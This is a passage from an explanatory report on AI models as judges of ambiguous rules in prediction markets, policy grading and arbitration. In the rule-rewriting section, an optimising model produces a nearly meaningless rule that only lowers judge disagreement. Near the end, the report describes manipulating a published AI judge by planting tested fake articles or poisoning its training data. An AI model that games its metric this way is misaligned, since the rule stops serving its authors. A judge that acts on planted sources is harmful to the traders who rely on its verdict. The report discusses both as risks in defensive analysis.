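A detailed checklist also seems to work better than a general question. In *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, Hall and Paschal (2026) had GPT-4.1 grade prediction-market rules from 0 to 3 on ten kinds of unclear drafting. According to Dong and colleagues, the grades predicted which markets users would later dispute with an AUC of about 0.75, meaning that a randomly chosen disputed market has a worse grade than a randomly chosen undisputed one about three times in four. Without such a checklist, Wen and colleagues'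 models did little better than chance at best when predicting disputes. The data and methods differ, but the comparison suggests that the wording of a rule has more to do with disputes than Wen and colleagues concluded.

Other experiments have checked whether a model's stated confidence falls on cases that divide people. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compared small models' confidence in scoring students' work with agreement among the human scorers.

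| Model | Average confidence, human scorers agreed | Average confidence, human scorers split |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| GPT Nano | 0.824 | 0.769 |
| Gemini Lite | 0.994 | 0.980 |

All three models were less confident when the human scorers had split, but the differences were small. Gemini Lite was still 98 percent confident on average in the split cases. A single confidence cut-off would not work for all three models, because Claude Haiku's average confidence on the split cases was higher than GPT Nano's on the unanimous ones.

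*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found no useful relationship between models' confidence and human disagreement in a test on politeness. Five people rated each of 498 requests, and the correlation between a model's confidence and the spread of their ratings was no stronger than 0.14 for all six models. The few statistically significant correlations went the wrong way, with models slightly more confident where people disagreed more. The two results may differ because people disagree for different reasons. Human scorers may split over a student's answer because it is hard to score, and that difficulty might also lower a model's confidence. People may disagree about politeness because they have different standards, even if each of them finds the case easy.

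*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used 13 models and data from 14 studies, and found that disagreement between models and people was concentrated in the texts that also divided the human coders. The paper infers that much of this disagreement reflects ambiguity in the text or the instructions. That is plausible, although a long or confusing text could also cause both people and models to make mistakes.

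Predicting how a panel will divide is harder. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) criticises earlier tests for asking models for an answer without telling them to consider that people might disagree. Its own test gives a model the same guidelines as the human annotators and compares the model's predicted split with the annotators' actual split. According to *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), related research by Ni and colleagues found that models generally struggle to predict these splits.

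### When the question itself lacks a detail

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 measures of confidence on 539 questions, each in several versions. One version had a single correct answer, and another left out a detail the reader would need, like "When was that building constructed?" A good measure should give low confidence to wrong answers and to any definite answer to an incomplete question.

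None of GPT-4.1's answers included a request for the missing detail, but this is weak evidence that it couldn't detect the problem, because it was prompted to provide "only the answer". The confidence figures are more informative. The table shows how well they identified the answers that deserved low confidence, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. "Spread" measures how much an answer's meaning varied over repeated runs.

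| Model | Stated confidence, complete questions | Stated confidence, incomplete ones added | Spread, complete questions | Spread, incomplete ones added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

The paper concludes that the newer models have the same problem as the older ones, since every score fell. But when the researchers added incomplete questions, GPT-4.1's stated confidence lost nearly two thirds of its value, while GPT-5.4's lost less than a tenth and GPT-5.6's about a fifth. On the mixed set, asking these newer models how sure they were worked better than checking whether they repeated their answers. Checking for repetition can miss an incomplete question because a model may settle on one building and name the same year every time.

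One more fact would have completed each of these questions. A vague word in a policy is a different problem, and a model that notices a missing building might not notice that "permanent" has two reasonable meanings.

### Models that may answer "hard to say"

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether current models will decline to choose in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* They asked 14 questions about each of 220 opinions from 110 US Supreme Court cases, such as whether the opinion followed the text of a law or its purpose. Three annotators with legal training and ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Any two annotators gave the same answer 69 percent of the time.

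Every model chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when the annotators had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three had given different answers. So these models give uncertain answers more often on questions that divide experts, at least when the answer format includes that option.

The result is encouraging but limited. When three annotators give three different answers, one of them must have chosen "Unknown/Hard to Say", so the models may partly have been matching that person's answer. That option also covers both opinions that don't discuss a subject and opinions that discuss it in a way that supports both sides, and only the second kind resembles an open question. Finally, the models were describing the reasoning in an opinion, not deciding a case, and a model might choose "hard to say" less often when asked for a ruling.

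Another part of the study shows that a model can sound settled about a question that divided the court. Given only the facts and the legal question, the models gave the majority's answer 91 percent of the time, although every case had a dissent. Zheng and colleagues think the models mostly remembered the outcomes. When the models also received a description of a dissenting justice's legal philosophy, without the name, they gave that justice's answer 41 percent of the time, up from 9 percent.

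### Tests that separate error from indeterminacy

Since no confidence figure can show whether a rule is open, a disputed verdict needs other tests. Four are fairly practical.

| Test | Result that suggests an error or a missing fact | Result that suggests indeterminacy |
|---|---|---|
| Add the missing facts and ask again | The judges now agree | They still disagree |
| Replace the disputed word with each of its possible meanings | The verdict is the same under every meaning, or the judge misapplies a meaning that is now clear | Each meaning leads clearly to a different verdict |
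| Ask for the best case for the opposite verdict | The argument has to ignore a clause or invent a fact | The argument needs only a different reading or a different weighting |
| Put the case to a human panel | Nearly everyone rejects the judge's verdict | Well-informed people divide |

Adding facts should come first because it takes little effort and can end a dispute like the one over the time of Khamenei's death. Research on people suggests that facts solve only part of the problem. Dong and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence followed from another, and many disagreements persisted after the participants got more context. Dong and colleagues also describe a 2023 method by Chen and Zhang that gives more context to people who are unsure and has people discuss the case when they are sure but disagree. This approach reduced both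 uncertainty and disagreement, while treating every case the same way tended to reduce one but worsen the other.

The test of replacing a word resembles the method in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). A model answers several clarified versions of a question, and disagreement between the answers suggests that the original was ambiguous. For the suit market, one version might define a suit as a matching jacket and trousers, and another might also require a traditional cut and a tie. A judge should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. If it answers "no" to both, it has probably misread something. The method can miss a reading that nobody thinks to include, and models do not reliably supply readings. None of the 26 models that marked the Thai bar exam consistently reproduced the strict examiner's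 reading.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) instead uses a second model to read several of the first model's answers and decide whether they differ because the question is unclear or because the first model lacks knowledge. This could help to choose between the first two tests, though the second model may lack the same knowledge as the first.

Asking for the opposing case would have helped with the sculptor's bathtub, because anyone arguing for coverage has to explain why paint counts as "water". Someone arguing either side of the Strategy market only has to decide whether the deadline applied to the sale or to its confirmation. The supreme court experiment suggests that models can often reach the losing side's answer if they start from its assumptions. But a fluent model can write a plausible argument for almost anything, so producing one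 proves little. Someone else has to check whether the argument contradicts the rule or the facts.

A human panel is the most direct test of whether a model's confident verdict hides an open question, provided its members have the same rule and facts as the model and can mark both verdicts as acceptable. The panel also has to be large enough to include people who take the minority view.

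## Ways to reduce disagreement or route it to people

Testing every disputed verdict would take a lot of time, so it would be better to have fewer disputes. One option is to give every judge the same method for reading the rule, as courts do when they read an ambiguous insurance term against the insurer.

### Prescribing a method of reading

In a study by He and colleagues, five open models judged whether chatbot answers from real conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. On 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The most divisive rule required an answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The models were unanimous on it in only about 6 percent of conversations.

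Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the researchers adapted the rules. Anthropic wrote each rule for choosing the better of two answers, and the researchers turned it into a requirement for a single answer. The adapted equality rule does not specify whether it applies to unrelated conversations, so a judge has to decide whether an answer about, say, a spreadsheet formula breaks it by not mentioning equality.

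The researchers then adapted 12 methods of reading from *Reading Law*, a handbook by Justice Antonin Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner. A judge using the Narrow method applies the ordinary meaning of the words and ignores their purpose, while one using the Broad method looks for what a reasonable author would have wanted the rule to achieve. Under Omitted Case, the judge adds nothing to the text to cover cases it leaves out. Under Negative Implication, the judge treats every list as complete. Surplus Meaning has the judge assume that every word adds something, and Harmonization has the judge prefer a reading that makes the parts of a rule compatible. The other six concern matters such as grammar and the scope of general words.

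All five models got the same method in their prompts and judged 5,000 conversations under the five rules they had disagreed on most. The table shows the average entropy of their verdicts. For one conversation, the entropy is 0 bits if all five models agree and 0.97 bits if they split 3 to 2.

| What the answer must do | No method | Most effective method | Least effective method |
|---|---|---|---|
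| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (Negative Implication) | 0.79 (Narrow) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (Surplus Meaning) | 0.71 (three tied) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (Negative Implication) | 0.67 (Omitted Case) |
| Minimize unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (Broad, Harmonization) | 0.55 (Negative Implication) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (Harmonization) | 0.57 (Consistent Usage) |

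Only 3 of the 60 combinations of rule and method increased disagreement, and only slightly. But a lot of disagreement remained, averaging 0.55 bits, which is what five judges would produce if they split 4 to 1 on about three quarters of the conversations and agreed on the rest. The method also has to suit the rule, since Negative Implication worked best for two of these rules and worst for another.

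Restricting the permitted readings doesn't always lower entropy, although He et al. reason that it must because judges have fewer readings to choose from. If 12 readers split 9 to 3, the entropy is 0.81 bits, and a restriction that leaves three readers on each side raises it to 1 bit.

A more serious objection is that choosing the method can decide the winner. In the Strategy bitcoin market, Omitted Case would favour "Yes", because the original rule set no deadline for confirming a sale. A Broad reading might favour "No" if the market's creator wanted a question that people could settle on time. Five judges given the same method might then all agree, but the traders would argue about the method instead. It would help to choose the method before anyone knows which side it favours. Omitting the method also favours one reading, since all five models leaned towards the Broad reading on average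 when given no instruction.

### Rewriting the rule

In their other experiment, He and colleagues changed the rules themselves. One judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, applied each of the 12 methods in turn to stand in for 12 reasonable interpreters. A smaller model proposed new wordings for the five rules on which these 12 readings disagreed most.

In the simpler version, the smaller model saw three conversations that had divided the readings and wrote ten candidate rules. The program kept the candidate with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping when a round improved the average by less than 0.01. The other version trained the smaller model by trial and error with this reward:

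reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the original text

The best rewrites of the original rules reduced disagreement on 5,000 new conversations, lowering entropy from 0.27–0.41 bits to 0.02–0.10 bits.

Lower entropy means that judges apply a rule more uniformly, which does not always make the rule better. A rule that an answer "must contain at least one word" would have an entropy of zero. The simpler version of the loop produced a real rule that was nearly as useless. It replaced "minimize long-term risks for humanity" with a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", whose presence judges can easily agree on.

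The reward for similarity discourages rewrites like that one, but it counts only changed characters, so it barely penalizes inserting "not" into a rule, which can reverse the rule's meaning. He and colleagues therefore had seven people check the rewrites for substantial shifts in meaning. They concluded that a person should review every rewrite and acknowledged that consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

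The rewrite of the rule on torture is a harder case. The original required an answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new version only requires that it not "promote or condone" them. It was unclear whether an answer about a spreadsheet met the original rule, but it plainly meets the new one. The change also weakens the rule, though, because a neutral description of torture arguably broke the original and would pass the new version. Going by the average score, four or five of the seven reviewers thought the rewrite mostly kept the original meaning.

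The reason some of the other rewrites worked is less clear. "Minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and entropy fell from 0.41 to 0.03. To a human reader, the new version seems about as vague as the old one. Perhaps with the new wording the judge gave the same verdict on nearly every ordinary conversation, whatever method it applied.

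Using a single model also made the loop target the wrong rules. The equality rule had an entropy of 0.81 among the five models but no more than 0.03 among one model's 12 readings, so the loop never selected it. The loop did rewrite the rules on torture and freedom of thought, which were among those the five models already applied most consistently. At least one model dissented in only 24 and 21 percent of conversations, respectively. Anyone who wants different companies' models to agree on a rule should measure disagreement among those models.

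Rewriting also has to happen before a dispute. The market's creator could have defined "suit" before anyone bet on Zelensky's clothes, and few traders would have complained about either definition. Polymarket's note on the Strategy market was a kind of rewrite, but it came after the sale, when traders had already placed their bets. Some rule-writers don't want a precise rule. Legislators, as He and colleagues point out, may leave a term vague to win enough votes for a law, or to let the law adapt to events they can't foresee.

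### Grading rules before use

Polymarket adds too many markets for people to rewrite every rule. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, collected 802,863 of its resolved markets, about three quarters of them from the first five months of 2026. That is nearly 4,000 new markets a day, so a way to identify the risky ones would be useful.

Hall and Paschal's *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* describes a promising way to identify contracts that are likely to be disputed. They developed a checklist of flaws with help from Claude and applied it to 10,000 contracts from Kalshi and Polymarket. They then trained a statistical model on the grades and on which contracts users had disputed. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract that it had not seen, the model picked out the disputed one about three times in four. The most informative flaws were a vaguely defined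 question, uncertainty about which person or organisation counts, and the lack of a named source.

Wen and colleagues found almost no such signal, but two differences between the studies could explain most of the gap. Wen and colleagues gave their models 12 examples, nine of them disputed, while Hall and Paschal's statistical model learned from the outcomes of thousands of contracts. Wen and colleagues also counted every dispute, whereas Hall and Paschal left out those that arose only because someone had proposed an answer too early, which often have nothing to do with the wording.

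The two scores also measure different things. Hall and Paschal measured how well their model ranks contracts by risk, while Wen and colleagues required a yes-or-no prediction, which penalises a model for a badly placed cut-off. But the cut-off can't explain the whole difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model Wen and colleagues tested, caught 34 percent of the disputed markets and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the others, which is a poor result at any cut-off.

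Mahrous and Di Pietro's much larger study supports Hall and Paschal. They had dispute records for 529,408 markets and used no language model to judge the rules. Their model predicted disputes from a market's subject, source, settings and simple measures of its text, such as reading difficulty. It gave a disputed market a higher risk of dispute than an undisputed one 78 percent of the time. Part of that accuracy comes from the subject rather than the drafting, so they also compared each disputed market with undisputed ones from the same period with similar subjects and sources. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23 percent higher odds of a dispute.

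That comparison also fits the idea that GPT-4o did worse than guessing because it rated carefully drafted rules as less likely to be disputed. Markets with any clause about an unusual event, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute, perhaps because creators add these clauses when they expect trouble. Among markets with such clauses, those that covered more possibilities had fewer disputes. A rule's wording can therefore help predict disputes, but a model needs training on real outcomes to use it this way.

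Even a good ranking produces mostly false alarms, because users disputed only 0.31 percent of the markets. If Polymarket had reviewed the riskiest 5 percent, it would have checked about 26,500 markets to find roughly 450 disputed ones, and it would have missed nearly 1,200 others. At ten minutes per review, that is about ten hours of work for each disputed market found. The reviews might still be worthwhile for large markets, since disputed markets accounted for 8.6 percent of the trading volume. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend using the scores to choose markets for human review rather than to reject them automatically.

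Finding a risky rule also doesn't prevent a dispute. Hall and Paschal acknowledge that some events may be both hard to judge and hard to write rules for. If so, better drafting would help less than their scores would lead one to expect. GPT-4.1 might also have recognised famous disputes, such as the one over Zelensky's suit, and graded those rules more harshly as a result. Hall and Paschal had not yet tested whether rewriting the flagged rules reduces disputes. A platform could test this by rewriting a random half of its risky rules before trading starts.

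### Fixing the judge before trading begins

a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* proposes telling traders in advance which judge will interpret a market's rules, even if some rules stay unclear. Its author is Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who also co-wrote the rule-grading study. A market's creator would name the exact language model version, the prompt and the sources the model may use. A blockchain would record these choices so that nobody could change them unnoticed. When the market ends, that model would run with that prompt and decide who gets paid.

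Hall argues that this judge would be more neutral than UMA's voters, because a model owns no tokens and has no bet on the outcome. He argues that it would also be harder to manipulate, because nobody can bribe a model. A cheat would have to corrupt its sources or plant misleading text in its training data long before the market opened. Hall concedes that models make mistakes, but argues that traders can allow for a known model's tendencies in their prices. He recommends starting with markets where little money is at stake.

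a16z crypto has a financial interest in this subject. It belongs to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose funds invest in crypto companies, and its disclosures state that some of the information it publishes may come from companies in its portfolio. Hall works with its research lab and advises technology companies, startups and blockchain protocols. Some of these businesses could gain if markets adopted his design.

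His own examples suggest that the design would solve fewer problems than he hopes. A market on when a US government shutdown would end relied on the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the site did not change until November 13, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. A fixed model that followed this rule would have given the same answer. Someone allegedly edited an online map that a market on Ukrainian territory used as its source, and a model using that map would also have given the wrong answer. On Venezuela's disputed presidential election, official information favoured Nicolás Maduro while credible reporting favoured the opposition, and naming a model doesn't settle which source should prevail.

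The design would help more with the suit and Strategy markets. It would have prevented large token holders from voting on their own bets and Polymarket from changing the Strategy rule after the sale. But it would also have ruled out clarifications, which are useful when a market's creator has overlooked something.

Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that identical runs can give different results. The chips that run these models perform thousands of calculations at once, and slight changes in the order in which the calculations finish can change the final text. A losing trader could rerun the judge, get the opposite verdict and reasonably ask why the first run should count.

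The Bankless article describes a possible fix from a company called EigenAI. Its system requires everyone to use the same type of chip and replaces standard mathematical software with versions that follow a strict order. In the company's own test, all 10,000 runs reportedly produced identical output. Anyone could then challenge a verdict by having independent verifiers repeat the calculation. The method is plausible, although the result comes from the company itself and Bankless covers crypto for an audience made up largely of crypto investors.

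Reproducible output would prove that nobody tampered with the run, but not that the answer was right or that a small change to the prompt would not have changed it. The sources would also have to be kept the same, since a model that searches the web a day later may find different pages. It would be simpler to run the model 25 times and take the majority verdict. That would settle most cases reliably, and a 13-to-12 result would show that the case was close.

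Another objection is that AI companies retire old models. The model chosen as judge could be retired before a two-year market ends, and its replacement might lean differently, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it reversed ten of its predecessor's 14 rulings for consumers. Open models largely avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy. They are usually somewhat less capable than the best commercial models, but keeping the same judge may matter more here than that difference in capability.

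Ast and his co-authors object that whoever writes the contract can name a favourable judge, and this is the hardest objection to answer. In a prediction market, traders can take either side and adjust the price to suit the model, so the choice of model may not favour anyone. But a company that writes its customers' terms is always on the same side, so it could test several models on its past disputes and name the one that ruled for it most often. A neutral body could choose the model instead, or the two sides could each strike names from a list, as parties sometimes do with human arbitrators.

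Publishing the judge in advance also makes cheating easier, because anyone with a copy of the model and prompt could privately try thousands of fake articles and plant only the one that worked. Hall recommends using many independent sources to make this harder. He also accepts that people would still have to decide what to do when a model's answer is obviously wrong. But if people can overturn the verdict, traders have to predict what those people will decide as well as what the model will answer.

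### How thresholds trade coverage for accuracy

Allowing a judge to abstain creates a trade-off between coverage, the share of cases it decides, and its accuracy on those cases. The counts from Kota's test of three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions illustrate this trade-off.

| Cases the models decide | Coverage | Accuracy on those cases | Cases sent to people | Model errors among the cases sent |
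|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 82.9% | 0 | 0 of 203 |
| Unanimous votes | 82% | 88.3% | 211 | 89 of 203 |
| Unanimous votes with higher confidence | 47% | 97.9% | 626 | 191 of 203 |

The strictest policy leaves only 12 errors uncaught, but people have to decide more than half of the questions. Which policy is best depends on what an error costs. Suppose reviewing a case costs *c*, a wrong verdict costs *L*, and human reviewers are wrong with probability *h*. If the model is wrong with probability *p*, the expected loss is *pL* without a review and *c + hL* with one. A review is therefore worthwhile when:

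p > h + c / L

If a review costs $50, an error costs $1,000 and reviewers are wrong 5 percent of the time, people should review any case where the model's chance of error is above 10 percent. On Kota's figures, that means the strictest policy, which is to review everything except the high-confidence unanimous questions. The model vote was wrong on only 2 percent of those questions and at least 25 percent of each other group. If an error costs $60, as with the card payment in the Kleros experiment, the same review is worthwhile only if the model's chance of error is above 88 percent. A company that handles thousands of such claims should still check a sample, because the same mistake could affect all of them.

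The formula assumes that one verdict is wrong. If the rule leaves the case open, a reviewer has no error to correct, and sending the case to a person only changes who makes the choice. Review may still be worthwhile if the person gives reasons and someone can appeal the decision.

A threshold also works only if the warning sign appears in the cases that need review. Repeating the question takes little effort, but it would have missed most of Qwen Max's disagreements with the official outcome in Wen and colleagues' test of disputed markets. The model differed from that outcome on 28 markets but varied its answers on only ten, so its answers were consistent on at least 18 of the 28. A panel of different models is a better check, but it can't supply a fact missing from all the models' evidence or a reading that none of them produces.

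An objection can also trigger escalation, as it does on Polymarket. This can catch mistakes even when every model is confident, because someone who stands to lose has a reason to look for them. But few people would risk Polymarket's $750 bond over a small bet. Free appeals would work better for small insurance claims and removed posts, although they would also attract more weak objections.

A judge that can't decide doesn't always have to pass the question to a person, because the rule can specify what happens in that case. Polymarket allows an even split, Kalshi in effect gave refunds on the Cardi B question, and insurance law favours the policyholder. Platforms seem to use such outcomes rarely. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's data, only 0.4 percent of markets ended in anything other than a clear "Yes" or "No", such as an even split or a cancellation.

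### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitration, sends every case its AI arbitrator handles to a person. It launched the AI arbitrator for construction cases in November 2025, according to its announcement *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association now also offers the service for commercial disputes between two parties who argue their case in documents, without live witnesses, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page.

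The software summarises each side's claims and evidence, and both parties check the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, the document that decides the case. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The parties never see the draft or the analysis. Both parties have to agree to the process. Filing a claim costs $2,500, which includes the arbitrator's pay.

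The association's descriptions of the software's role do not quite match. Under its rules, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", but according to its web page, the software does not make case decisions. Both can be formally true, since only the signed award is binding. How much the person decides in practice depends on how closely they check the draft.

*Will AI Arbitrators Work?* (2025), a post on the legal blog Simple Justice, argues that careful human review may cancel the speed that makes AI attractive, while a lazy arbitrator may simply approve the AI's draft. The association's timetable weakens the first objection. The other party has 10 business days to agree, and the main submissions and replies can take another 30. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for feedback on the summaries, so removing the human would save a week at most. The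 association reports that cases finish 20 to 25 percent faster and cost 35 to 45 percent less, even with a person reviewing each one.

An arbitrator who starts with a finished, well-written draft may not notice that the contract supports another reading. After issuing the award, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors, and American courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision on its merits. The arbitrator's review of the draft is therefore the main protection against a confidently worded mistake.

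The American Arbitration Association limits this risk by choosing which cases its AI arbitrator handles. In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025), it answered "Not yet" when asked whether the system suited complex or subjective disputes. The association trained the first version on real construction awards, which should help with familiar disputes but could also lead the software to apply the usual reading to an unusual contract.

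The parties' right to refuse the AI process is another protection, but it also lets them select which cases the AI decides. In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision based on the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator. A party could use it to settle a weak claim early, or to refuse the AI process because the software seems to favour the other side's reading. The remaining cases would then be those in which both sides expect to do well, and many of those may be contested.

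The law firm Travers Smith has suggested that parties would want to know in each case whether the human arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. Publishing the overall rate of overturned decisions would help too, though a low rate could mean that the AI's drafts are good or that arbitrators barely check them. The association could find out which by asking a second arbitrator to decide some cases without seeing the draft. If the two arbitrators often disagreed and the first usually sided with the draft, the draft would probably be influencing the result.
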